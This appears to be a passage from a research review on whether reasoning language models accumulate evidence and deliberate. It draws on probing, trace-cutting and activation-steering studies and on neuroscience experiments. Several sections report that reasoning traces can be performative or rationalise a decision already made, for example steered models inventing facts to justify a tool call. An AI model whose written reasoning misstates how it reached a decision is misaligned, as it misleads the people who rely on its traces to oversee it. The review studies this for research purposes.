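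On the easier questions, probes and forced answers predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the trace, long before Gemini could. On the hard questions, all three methods could barely predict R1's answer at first, then improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between the probe's and Gemini's rates of improvement, where zero means they improved together. For R1, the difference was 0.42 on the easier questions and 0.01 on the hard ones. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.44 and 0.23, so its traces lagged behind its activations even on hard questions, though by less.

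The probe is unlikely to have succeeded by memorising subject matter, since Boppana and colleagues trained it on the easier questions and it also worked on the hard ones. However, predicting an answer doesn't show that the system has committed to it, because an accumulator's answer should often be predictable before the accumulator stops. In the urn game, for example, an observer who sees a lead of four can predict the player's final answer with 86 per cent accuracy, although the player still has about 24 draws to go on average.

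Such a lead cannot easily explain the most extreme cases. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on the easier questions, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90 per cent throughout. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe favoured the final answer from the start, but the trace described a need to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. Repeated runs that all ended in the same answer would strengthen the case that the answer was fixed at the start.

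Other traces included real changes. On a question about Python, the probe's initial prediction was the answer that would be right for version 2, and it switched at about the point where the trace stated that the question concerned version 3. Backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realisations were more than twice as common, per step, in traces where the probe was not consistently confident (4.5 per cent of steps against 2.0 per cent). This is weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that they occurred "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts.

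Such remarks also did not reliably mark the moment of change, so a researcher cannot date a change in the decision by looking for words such as "wait" in the trace. For R1 on the easier questions, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a shift in the probe as at other times, but there was no such pattern on the hard questions. For gpt-oss-120b, the remarks tended to come before the shift, and the results depended on how many steps the researchers counted.

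How early the answer appears also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues gave the easier questions to smaller models trained on R1's traces. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the trace. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters and could probably answer many of these questions without reasoning first.

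Simple probes that read one token's activations at a time performed near chance at every layer and position, which matters for the claim that a model keeps a running total. Only probes that could combine information from the whole sequence succeeded. The model may leave relevant information at scattered points and retrieve it with attention, rather than carry its current answer from token to token. Or it may carry the answer in a form that changes along the trace, which a simple probe would miss. In either case, the successful probes do not show that a single state holds the decision, and they might combine information that the model itself has not yet combined.

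### Cutting the trace at every tenth

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces from three Qwen3 and two gpt-oss models at every tenth of their length and forced the models to answer from each partial trace. They used GPQA Diamond and more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. The models answered between 31 and 42 per cent of the GPQA questions correctly with no trace, and between 49 and 73 per cent with the full trace. The probability of the final answer also rose as more of the trace was included.

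To find out what produced the improvement, Ballon and colleagues replaced the traces with other text of the same length. The table compares accuracy with each kind of text to accuracy with no trace, across all five models and both benchmarks.

| Text given to the model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Its own full trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
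| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace from another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

The content of the trace therefore matters on these questions, as it did in the experiment by Carlon and colleagues. The smooth curves do not show that the answers formed gradually, because they are averages over many questions, like the average in the invented table. The largest gains also came in the last 40 per cent of the trace, when many traces may already have stated a conclusion that the model only had to copy.

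The researchers also counted how often the leading answer changed from one tenth of the trace to the next. On MMLU-Pro, changes became rarer as the trace went on, as they would in an accumulator with a growing lead. On GPQA, they stayed about equally common through most of the trace. Between 7 and 11 per cent of GPQA questions were answered correctly with no trace but incorrectly with the full one, so late changes were not always improvements.

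Confidence rose at similar rates for right and wrong answers and ended at nearly the same level for both. An accumulator with a fixed boundary would produce this pattern, since the urn player stops at a lead of 8 whether or not the lead favours the right urn. But so would a model that copies whatever conclusion its trace contains.

Forcing a model to answer can give a misleading picture of its decision, as happened with Qwen3-8B. In 27 per cent of its traces, the model used a formatting command that draws a box around an answer. This made it more likely to answer "A" when the researchers then asked for a single letter, and its accuracy fell sharply over the last 10 per cent of the trace. A researcher who did not check the text might have concluded that the model often abandoned a correct decision at the last moment.

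A forced answer can also differ from the one a model would give after more reasoning. Ballon and colleagues took the first fifth of reasoning traces that had led one model to a wrong GPQA answer and gave them to another, usually stronger model. The second model was right 21 to 34 per cent of the time when it had to answer at once, but 43 to 68 per cent when it could continue reasoning.

### When the answer appears in the layers

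In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to follow nine open models through seven benchmarks. At each step of a trace, they treated the model as committed if the correct answer's probability was above 30 per cent. They also checked whether the correct answer had already appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on 61.9 per cent of steps on average, but this ranged from 4 to 92 per cent across models and benchmarks.

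These measures are rough. A model that favoured the right answer and a wrong one equally would count as committed to the right one, though the researchers report similar results with thresholds from 10 to 50 per cent. A model that strongly favoured a wrong answer would count as uncommitted. A trace that listed the correct option among several would count as having reached it. Two unrelated signals, each present half the time, would agree on 50 per cent of steps by chance.

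The tuned lens agreed with the logit lens readout on at least 99 per cent of the steps tested, but Patchscopes agreed on only about 75 per cent. In nearly all the disagreements, Patchscopes found the answer and the logit lens did not. The logit lens may therefore place many commitments later than they occur.

In the most common type of mismatch, 58 per cent of the total, the internal signal hardly changed during a step while the trace continued. Li and colleagues interpret these steps as text written after the model had committed. However, 85 per cent of them occurred without premature convergence, in which the signal locks onto the answer at least two steps before the text states it. The 58 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how often an answer was ready before the text revealed it.

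Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher when the researchers cut traces at these steps than when they cut at random ones. That fits their interpretation, but these steps may also tend to come later, after the model has done more of the useful work. Removing the answer's direction from the activations also changed some answers (see the next section).

Traces also tended to improve accuracy most on the benchmarks where the two measures agreed least (correlation −0.42). Much of this correlation came from ProsQA, a set of planning problems. A trace cannot improve an answer that was settled before the trace began, so on problems like these an early signal may be closer to a first guess than to a commitment.

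Within a forward pass, the correct answer's probability stayed near chance in the early layers, rose through the middle ones and often increased sharply near the top. This curve is again an average, and the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, so the rise could come from evidence accumulating across layers or from answers that appear suddenly at different depths.

### Looking for a fitted memory in activations

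These studies look for answers, but *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* went further and compared activations with the variables of a behavioural model. In its game, players look for the button that favours red. The researchers fitted the behavioural model to 38 agents: 36 combinations of language model and setting, the pooled human players, and an optimal player. For each round, the fitted model gives a memory state, which is the evidence so far for each button after any forgetting.

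The model fit the agents' behaviour well. For all 38 agents, it predicted held-out choices better than the agent's overall preference for each button did. In simulated games, it also came close to reproducing the accuracy each agent lost by misusing its evidence (a correlation of 0.95 across agents). It reproduced the loss from pressing uninformative buttons less well (0.75).

The researchers then recorded activations from gpt-oss-20b during 50 games at low effort and 50 at high effort. Probes trained and tested at the same setting explained more than 80 per cent of the variance in the chosen button. But a probe trained at one setting failed almost completely at the other, so the probes did not identify a format for the choice common to both settings.

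In one example game used to compare activations with the fitted memory, the evidence favoured button C until about round 11 and then button A. At high effort, the fitted memory followed the change. The activations moved away from their typical state for C in round 12, and from round 14 they were closest to the typical state for A. At low effort, both the fitted memory and the activations stayed with C.

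This match is much weaker evidence than the behavioural fit. It comes from one game, and the researchers call it correlational and say they did not try to identify the fitted variables inside the model. They took activations from the last five tokens of each trace, where the text may already have named the button. They also tracked the game in layer 1, close to the input, where activations still largely reflect the words. They defined the typical states by the buttons chosen, so the activations may show only which button the model pressed, which is what the behavioural model was fitted to predict.

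A stronger test would compare rounds in which the language model chose the same button on different amounts of evidence. If the activations encode the fitted memory, they should differ between a narrow lead for C and a wide one before the trace mentions either. Researchers would need to show this across many games.

### What gradual, sudden and early decisions imply

Gradual change is evidence of accumulation only if it appears in single runs. The changes should also match the evidence, so that a red ball moves the internal signal towards urn A by a similar amount at whatever point the model processes it. Researchers can borrow a test that Steinemann and colleagues applied to monkeys. Later readings of the signal should predict the answer better than earlier ones, and the earlier ones should add little to the prediction once the later ones are known. A signal that passes could still reflect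 a tally written in the text.

A sudden change does not rule out accumulation. The rats accumulated clicks before they committed, and the leading answer can switch abruptly even if the evidence changes slowly. In the urn game, two blue balls turn a red lead of one into a blue lead of one. Researchers should therefore track the log odds between the answers, not just the leading answer. If the log odds stay flat and then jump, the model more likely completed a calculation or found an approach that worked than accumulated evidence gradually.

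The clicks experiment also suggests a way to test for a boundary. Researchers could give a model evidence in a fixed order, estimate when it commits in each run, and measure the integration kernel before and after that moment. If the model accumulates evidence up to a boundary, only the evidence it processes before committing should affect the answer.

If a model's answer is fixed before its trace begins, the model did not accumulate evidence by writing the trace, though it may have done so while reading the prompt or across its layers. This can vary between questions, even for the same model. About 41 per cent of R1's traces on the easier questions seemed settled from the start. Fitting a diffusion model to all of these traces together would count tokens written after the decision as time spent deciding, and could make R1 look most cautious on questions it could answer immediately.

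## Altering the trace or the internal state

If a probe can predict a system's choice, the system contains the relevant information but may not use it. A kitchen clock can be used to predict when a train will leave, but stopping the clock would not delay the train. To test whether the system uses the quantity the probe measures, researchers have to change that quantity and see whether the choice changes. Neuroscientists ran this kind of test on LIP, the brain area whose ramping activity had been their best evidence of accumulation.

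### Silencing LIP in monkeys

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from LIP and from MT, an area that responds to motion itself, while two monkeys judged the direction of a moving pattern. If a monkey saw the same pattern twice and chose differently each time, an observer could tell which choice it made on which trial 70 per cent of the time from the firing of a typical LIP cell, and 54 per cent of the time from that of a typical MT cell.

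The researchers then injected a drug that silences cells. Silencing part of MT cut the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5 per cent. Silencing part of LIP, in 21 sessions, cut it by only 3.7 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Silencing LIP also did not bias the monkeys towards either answer or alter their integration kernels. The drug was clearly working, because the same monkeys became less likely to look towards the affected side when free to look at either of two targets.

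Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, replied that LIP does contribute, but that other cells can take over. They silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue in four monkeys. In the first 100 trials, all four chose the target on the affected side less often. This bias faded almost completely by the 500th trial, although the cells were still silent, so averaging over a long session could hide it.

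Katz and colleagues looked for compensation within and across sessions and found no sign of it. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier experiment silenced too few of the relevant cells, so neighbouring cells compensated almost at once. Neuroscience News' *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions* gives another explanation, that the 2016 experiment tested only LIP's role in planning eye movements. It bases this on a later experiment in which silencing LIP did impair decisions about visual patterns.

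The later results make it likely that LIP plays some part in these decisions. But even the larger inactivation mainly biased the monkeys towards one side, and its effects on sensitivity were inconsistent. A signal can therefore closely resemble accumulating evidence even if the system can decide nearly as well without it.

### Adding to the decision variable

Silencing a state can show that the system's behaviour depends on it, but not that the state holds a sum of evidence. To test whether it does, researchers can add a known amount to the state and check whether the system responds as it would to extra evidence.

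Experiments on monkeys provide a precedent. Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006), in *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, electrically stimulated LIP cells, and the monkeys more often chose the target associated with those cells. According to Jeurissen and colleagues, the bias was small, and response times changed by about as much as expected from a shift in the decision variable. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003), in *Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions*, stimulated area MT and also changed both the choices and their speed, as if the monkeys had received more evidence for one direction and against the other.

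In the urn game, adding four to the red lead at the start should have the same effect as showing the player four extra red balls. The table compares this with two other interventions that favour urn A. As before, the urns are 60/40 and the player needs a lead of 8.

| Intervention | Right answers, urn A | Average draws, urn A | Right answers, urn B | Average draws, urn B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 37 | 96% | 37 |
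| Add four to the red lead at the start | 99% | 20 | 80% | 44 |
| Make every draw 5 percentage points more likely to look red | 99% | 26 | 83% | 53 |
| Change one in six "urn B" answers to "urn A" at the end | 97% | 37 | 80% | 37 |

All three interventions lower accuracy on urn B by a similar amount, so the choices barely distinguish them, but the number of draws does. Adding to the lead or to the evidence makes games with urn A shorter and games with urn B longer, while changing the answer at the end doesn't affect the length of either. Flipping a model's answer is therefore weak evidence that the researcher has found an accumulator.

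Researchers can also predict the size of the effect. In a letter-counting task, they could measure how far one extra A moves the internal signal and then add that amount themselves. The model's preference for A should change as much as it does after a real A. Adding twice that amount should have the effect of two As, and two Bs should then cancel it.

Confidence should change too. *Playing the electric light orchestra* describes monkeys that could decline to decide and take a small, certain reward. Stimulating MT affected their choices and confidence much as changing the visible motion would have. The review adds that researchers would need to record from LIP during the stimulation to see whether it changed the course of the decision variable. The equivalent experiment is easy in an open language model, where researchers can alter one layer and record the later ones in the same run.

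Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, carried out part of this test. They showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of an assistant answering questions as a certain persona would, such as a narcissist. They then asked whether a new statement was something the model would say. They also steered the model towards or away from the persona by adding a direction to its activations. Their equation for the result is

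log odds of the persona's answer = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

Here m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and b is the model's initial leaning. The researchers estimated a, b, γ and α from the data. Steering adds a constant to the log odds, and each new example adds a little less than the one before.

As an invented example, suppose the log odds start at −4 and N examples add half the square root of N. The model then needs 64 examples to reach even odds. Steering should reduce this to 36 if it adds 1 to the log odds, and to 16 if it adds 2. In the experiment, the equation's predictions of how many examples the model would need had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual numbers. The persona's answer to half of the statements was "no", so the steering did not work merely by making "yes" more likely.

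This is good evidence that steering and examples combine additively, but not that steering altered a running total, since a bias applied after the model had summed the examples would produce the same equation. All the examples favoured the persona, so the experiment did not test whether contrary examples would subtract from the total. The model answered without writing a reasoning trace, so there was no decision time to measure.

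### Suppressing "wait" and skipping the trace

Researchers can alter the written trace without knowing where the model stores information. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, prevented a small reasoning model from writing words such as "wait", "hmm", "however" and "alternatively". Its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems hardly changed, and its responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter.

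This suggests that the words are mostly unnecessary, but a model can reconsider an answer without announcing it. The token limit also complicates the comparison, because many of the model's original failures came from excessive checking or running out of tokens. Shorter responses may therefore have raised accuracy by as much as the loss of reflection lowered it.

In another test, the researchers inserted one "wait" into responses that had contained none. This made another "wait" about 100 times as likely over the next 20 positions. Some of a trace's length may therefore come from wording that reinforces itself, even if the evidence is already clear.

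*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) replaced the whole trace with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking" and let a 32-billion-parameter model continue. On two sets of theorem-proving problems, the model did as well as with a full trace while using less than a third of the tokens. On the other benchmarks, it was less accurate when it had only one attempt. The model still wrote out a solution step by step, so any weighing could have happened there instead.

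Replacing parts of a trace can show which parts matter. Li and colleagues, who used the logit lens on nine models, replaced single steps with text of the same length from another question. When the step came after the model seemed to have settled on its answer, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Replacing neighbouring or randomly chosen steps lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Even these losses are small, probably because traces are repetitive and the model could read the surrounding text.

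Replacing more of the trace can have a much larger effect. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move around a grid to fetch a key and unlock a door. When they transplanted part of a trace from a different decision and forced the model to act, its action tended to follow the transplanted text. Editing the model's activations was far less effective, even where probes could easily read information from them.

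### Steering the decision to use a tool

An assistant often has to decide whether to answer a request directly or call a tool, such as a weather service. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, make this decision before they start to write. The study used two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, which mix requests that need a tool with requests that do not.

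A simple probe was trained on the activations just before the first token of the trace. Given one run that ended in a tool call and one that did not, it rated the first higher more than 90 per cent of the time, for both models on both benchmarks. The probe became less accurate early in the trace and was almost perfect by the end.

The probe may have detected only whether one of the tools listed in the prompt suited the request, so its early success does not show that the decision was already fixed. Its predictions before the trace matched its predictions at the end of the trace a little over 80 per cent of the time, so some of them changed.

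To steer the models, the researchers averaged the activations that preceded tool calls and subtracted the average for the other runs. Adding this difference should encourage a tool call, and subtracting it should discourage one. They steered only against the model's original choice, using 100 requests for each combination of model, benchmark and direction. They report that steering flipped between 7 and 79 per cent of decisions. The table gives the results at the strongest setting.

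| Model | When2Call, towards a tool | When2Call, away from a tool | BFCL, towards a tool | BFCL, away from a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 62% | 49% | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 21% | 11% | 79% | 58% |

Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the flips did not come merely from disturbing the network. Stronger steering usually flipped more decisions. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the share that switched to a tool rose from 16 to 38 to 62 per cent as steering strength increased.

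In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model wrote in its trace that the tool could not play music, and it declined. With steering, the model still wrote in its trace that the request was about playing music, but then treated the volume tool as the way to play the song and set the volume to 100.

Two other language models compared the original and steered responses. They agreed on how to classify 161 flips towards a tool call. In 156 of these, the steered model's trace included an invented fact or intention to justify the call, or acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it. But in 61 of the 88 flips where steering prevented a tool call, the main change was that the model hesitated more or wavered between the options in its trace.

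Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that traces often rationalise a decision that steering has already changed. However, they applied the steering both while the model read the prompt and throughout its response, so it may have led the model to write a bad argument for using the tool, and that argument may then have led to the tool call. To separate the two explanations, researchers could steer only before the trace begins, or give the steered trace to the same model without steering. If the trace alone produced the tool call, it would be part of the cause.

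An accumulator should take longer when something pushes it against the evidence, as the player does with urn B, and finish sooner when the push agrees with the evidence. In runs that flipped, the steered traces were on average 1.05 to 2.02 times as long as the originals, which fits the first prediction. The second was not tested, because the researchers did not steer models towards choices they were already making.

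In all eight combinations, the decisions that flipped had longer original traces, on average, than those that didn't. This could be because long traces came from weak evidence, which is easier to outweigh, or because they gave the steering more tokens to act on.

### Removing the answer's direction

Li and colleagues intervened closer to the output. Each possible answer token has a direction in the activations that raises its score in the model's final step. The researchers reduced the activations' component along the correct answer's direction and counted how often the model's answer switched between right and wrong.

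The largest changes were 23 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and, on planning problems, 38 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and 55 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter one, though this last figure comes from only 20 questions. The researchers tried four strengths and reported the one that most affected the answer's probability, which they acknowledge may overstate the effect of any single setting.

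Only the weakest strength, 1, removes the component exactly. A strength of 10 reverses the component and makes it nine times its original size, which pushes the model strongly away from the answer. In late layers, where the effect tended to be largest, such a push can lower the answer's score directly. The result supports the claim that this direction affects the output, but it provides little evidence about whether the model used the direction while forming its decision.

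### A running count in Claude

The strongest evidence that a language model uses an internal running count comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025. The paper examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to work out how many characters the current line already contains, although its input consists of tokens of varying length and doesn't show the page layout.

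After the first layer, a simple probe could predict the character count, explaining 98.5 per cent of its variance. As the count rose, the activations moved along a curve that spanned about six dimensions, rather than along a straight line.

The researchers first erased those six or so dimensions. This made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its other predictions. They then replaced the count with a different one. One passage had lines of up to 50 characters, and the current line contained 42. The next word, "aluminum", did not fit, so the model would normally start a new line. Substituting activations typical of other counts changed whether the model started a new line.

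This is much better evidence than a successful probe, because the researchers knew what the state was supposed to represent, set it to a specific new value and saw the expected kind of change in one particular behaviour. They also traced the later steps, in which the model compares the count with the line width and then checks whether the next word will fit in the space left.

Still, a count of characters is not evidence for one option over another. The count only rises until the next line begins, whereas a decision variable must also fall when contrary evidence arrives. The text has no noise for the model to average out, and no boundary determines how long the model keeps gathering evidence. Attention heads, mostly in the first two layers, compute the count from the preceding text at each token instead of updating a running total. To show evidence accumulation with the same method, researchers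 would need to find the model's representation of A's lead over B in a task like letter counting, substitute a different lead, and predict the new choice.

### How interventions can mislead

Strong steering can push activations outside the range the network normally produces, and the answer may then change because the computation has broken down. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) checks for this by adding random vectors of the same size, which should have much less effect than the steering vector. Changing the strength in small steps also helps, but *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) notes that researchers rarely do this systematically.

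*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) shows the value of testing an intervention at intermediate strengths. At five strengths from most negative to most positive, Llama-3.1-8B gave wrong answers 55, 78, 53, 80 and 80 per cent of the time. Testing only the two extremes would have shown a clear effect in the expected direction. The paper draws no causal conclusion because the effect did not rise steadily in any of the models tested.

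A failed intervention can also mislead, because the system may compensate for it. The monkeys' brains compensated for the loss of LIP over hundreds of trials. A language model does not learn between separate runs, but it can recover lost information within one. If a researcher erases the lead from the activations at one token, the model can still recover it at later tokens by attending to the prompt or to a tally in the trace. Gurnee and colleagues therefore changed the count at two tokens and in three layers at once. *Represented but misread* (2026) also steers along the direction in which the model's own answers vary, which is a useful check. If that does not change the answers, the failure of another direction is only weak evidence that the model does not use it.

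One direction can also change several things at once, because subtracting the average activations of two groups of runs captures everything that differs between the groups. The tool-call direction may represent the decision to use a tool, how well the available tools suit the request, or both. In the urn game, these correspond to the lead and the colour of the balls, respectively. Electrical stimulation has a similar problem because it can activate connected brain areas, which Katz and colleagues cite as a reason for caution about the LIP stimulation results.

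*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tests for one such side effect by comparing how much steering changes the probability of correct words and of random ones. Researchers who alter a supposed record of the lead could also ask the model about things the change shouldn't affect. Changing the lead from two As to two Bs should reverse the model's choice, but the model should still be able to report how many letters it saw and which came last.

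## Testing for deliberation as well as accumulation

A thermostat can accumulate evidence without deliberating. Suppose it keeps a running average of noisy temperature readings and turns the heating on when the average falls below 19 degrees. Each reading contributes to the decision, but the thermostat never compares what would happen with the heating on and with it off.

A program that searches for mathematical proofs may, conversely, deliberate without accumulating evidence. Given a conjecture, it looks for both a proof and a counterexample, dropping approaches that fail and pursuing those that look promising. It has no noise to average out and keeps no running total, since a single counterexample refutes the conjecture however many steps had pointed the other way. If this counts as weighing considerations for and against, the program deliberates. A researcher who looked only for a decision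 variable would miss that, so deliberation needs its own tests.

### Marks of deliberation

The table lists four marks that researchers can test for in a language model.

| Mark | How to test for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The system represents alternatives | Look in the activations for options it did not choose and what it expects from each | Only the chosen option ever appears |
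| Considerations change the choice | Add, remove or reverse a consideration | The choice stays the same |
| The outcome is open at the start | Run the same prompt many times and force early answers | Every run ends in the answer the model would have given at once |
| Effort goes where further thought is worth its cost | Vary how much more thinking could help and what it costs | Effort responds to neither |

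None of these marks is enough alone to show deliberation. Temperature readings change what a thermostat does, and the outcome of a coin toss is open at the start, but neither involves deliberation. The considerations in a trace may also be rationalisations, as they seemed to be in many of the steered tool calls described earlier.

An outcome can be open even if it is predictable. A proof search without randomness always reaches the same result from the same conjecture, but no part of the program holds that result before the search. For a reasoning model, openness means that the answer is not already fixed when the trace begins. In the study of early commitment, DeepSeek-R1's answers often seemed to be fixed by then on easier questions but not on hard ones. Claims that a model deliberates should therefore specify the kind of question.

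### Who would ask for more

Some philosophers would not accept these marks as sufficient. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe practical reason as the capacity for "resolving, through reflection, the question of what one is to do". Reflection seems to require a thinker who understands the considerations and responds to them because they are reasons. Paul Boghossian similarly holds that to make an inference, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion. One reason for this requirement is that we blame people for reasoning badly only if drawing the conclusion was something they did.

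Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, turn this kind of demand into a test. Someone who vomited after eating lutefisk will feel sick at the smell of it, even after learning that poison caused the vomiting. The link between the smell and the nausea is an association, so reasons cannot remove it. Only certain kinds of experience can, such as repeatedly smelling lutefisk without getting sick. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that language models change only through experience of this kind. They compare further training on text to repeated exposure, and training with human ratings to reward and punishment. They conclude that if language models think at all, they probably only associate.

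They acknowledge that conversation is their hardest case, because telling a model something can change its answer immediately, but they deny that this is rational persuasion. Researchers can at least test whether a consideration's effect depends on its relevance. Suppose a model is choosing a flat for someone who cannot climb stairs, and one flat is in a building without a lift. Learning that this flat is on the ground floor should remove the objection, while learning that it is on the fifth floor should not. A model that merely associated "no lift" with rejection would reject the flat in both cases.

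The models Kawada and Kellis tested gave mixed results on this kind of relevance. They sensibly ignored repeated messages but adopted solutions they had rejected.

A sceptic could still say that a model which passed the flat test had only learned subtler associations. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) similarly holds that a language model's inference is purely statistical and merely maps onto human reasoning. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues, by contrast, that choosing the right text is a very hard inference problem, even for a model that repeats its training data. The two sides could agree on how every experiment would turn out, so researchers can test the four marks without settling this dispute.

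### The value of another step

The fourth mark needs a measure of what further thought is worth. The value of a computation, as *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) defines it, is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of deliberating. For a single step, Wang writes this as

value of one more step = E[V(after the step) − V(now)] − cost

Here V is the expected payoff of stopping with the best answer available, and E is the average over what the step might reveal.

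Suppose naming the right urn in the 60/40 urn game pays £10. A player who guesses without drawing can expect £5. One draw raises this to £6, so the first draw is worth £1 minus its cost. If the ball is red, urn A has a probability of 60 per cent. A second draw on its own is then worth nothing, because another red ball would leave the player naming A and a blue one would only make the odds even. But two more draws could put blue ahead and change the player's choice. This raises the expected payoff by 48p to £6.48, so the two draws are worth buying at 20p each.

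Further thought is therefore valuable only if it might change the choice. A decider who looks only one step ahead can stop too early.

Abandoning hopeless problems is also evidence that a system is allocating effort well rather than accumulating to a fixed boundary. If both urns are secretly 50/50, a player with a fixed boundary keeps drawing even though more draws can't help. A player who tracked the value of drawing, and knew that such urns were possible, would eventually give up.

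### Twelve million games of chess

*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people allocate their thinking in over 12 million online games. For each position, the chess engine Stockfish chose one move after a very shallow search and one after a deep search. The benefit of computation was the difference in the probability of winning between the two moves, as estimated by the deep search. In one position, the shallow search chose to capture a pawn with the queen, which allowed a forced checkmate. The deep search found a queen move that prevented the checkmate, so the benefit was large. In another position, both searches chose the same capture, so the benefit was zero.

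Under all 11 time limits, players thought for longer when the benefit was larger. As the benefit rose from 0 to 40 percentage points, the average time per move rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. The relationship was somewhat stronger among better players.

Players cannot know how much thinking will help until they have done it. Russek and colleagues therefore also calculated the expected benefit of thinking, which is high when several moves look similarly good and their true value is uncertain. This estimate predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Even in positions where the deep search would have changed nothing, players took longer when the expected benefit was high.

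The researchers also measured how much thinking reduced players' chances of winning, using how those chances fell as their clocks ran down. Each extra second reduced them more the longer a player had already spent on the move, and more when little time was left. A player who weighed this loss against the benefit of thinking would think longer as the benefit rose, but by less and less. The real players did the same, though they adjusted less to the time remaining than such a player would. The study does not show how people do this, and they may follow rules of thumb without estimating the benefit or the loss.

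### A network that chooses when to plan

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, built a small network that can serve as a positive control because they gave it the ability to deliberate. The network had 20 seconds to reach a goal in a maze as many times as possible, starting from a new place each time. At each step, it could either move, which took 400 milliseconds, or imagine a route of up to eight moves, which took 120 milliseconds. The result of the imagined route then became part of its input. The network had to learn when imagining a route was worth the time.

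After training, the network imagined a route on about 30 per cent of its steps. It became more likely to make the first move of an imagined route if that route reached the goal, and less likely if the route failed. Forcing it to imagine more routes before moving shortened its path to the goal and made it less uncertain. Most of this improvement disappeared when the researchers blocked the results of the imagined routes, so extra processing time alone did not explain it.

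The network also imagined routes at useful times. It collected fewer rewards when the researchers prevented it from imagining routes, and also when they let it imagine the same number at random times. The second result is good evidence for the fourth mark because only the timing changed. A similar experiment on a reasoning model could keep the total number of tokens constant and shuffle how many each question received.

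In the same mazes, 94 people tended to think longer where the network was more likely to imagine a route. The correlation was only 0.19, and it fell to 0.07 after Jensen and colleagues accounted for distance to the goal. These correlations are for single moves, which are noisier than the averages de Varda and colleagues used to compare people's times with trace lengths. Still, a system designed to deliberate may match human timing only weakly, so a weak match is not strong evidence against deliberation.

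### Failed attempts by people and models

A reasoning model may write more on problems that take people longer but still differ from people in how it allocates effort once it runs into difficulty. Wang calls sensitivity to difficulty "difficulty registration" and the distribution of further work "deliberation allocation". Wang measured both using data from de Varda and colleagues.

On the 400 visual puzzles introduced in the section on fitting, reasoning models did tend to write longer traces for harder puzzles. Across puzzles, the correlations between their trace lengths and human times ranged from 0.16 to 0.30. DeepSeek-V3, which writes no separate reasoning trace, had a correlation of −0.05.

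When Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, people and models showed opposite patterns. People's successful attempts lasted about 27 per cent longer than their failed ones. In a separate analysis of the models, failed traces were about 26 per cent longer than successful ones. In the main analysis, Wang combined both groups and estimated the difference at −0.66 log units (95 per cent interval −0.81 to −0.50), which means the ratio of successful to failed duration was about half as large for models as for people.

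People sometimes worked on a puzzle at length and still failed. The slowest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 79 edits to the puzzle grid, compared with 16 for the fastest quarter. Accounting for the number of edits roughly halved the link between success and time, so part of the extra time on successful attempts went into working on the grid. The models' failed traces contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful traces of the same length.

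The results on two other tasks were less clear:

- On short questions about physical and social situations, the difference between people and models was −0.41 log units. The models' failed traces were longer, but the tendency for people's successful attempts to last longer was not statistically significant.
- On relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the groups separately. When Wang analysed them together on the 58 problems they shared, the models' pattern reversed and the difference was −0.97. Each model made only five to eight errors on this task, so the reversal may say more about the method of analysis than about the models.

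The main weakness of the study is that each model attempted each problem only once. A puzzle may have been harder for the models that failed it. The human data have a similar problem because they do not identify participants. People who try harder may both take longer and succeed more often.

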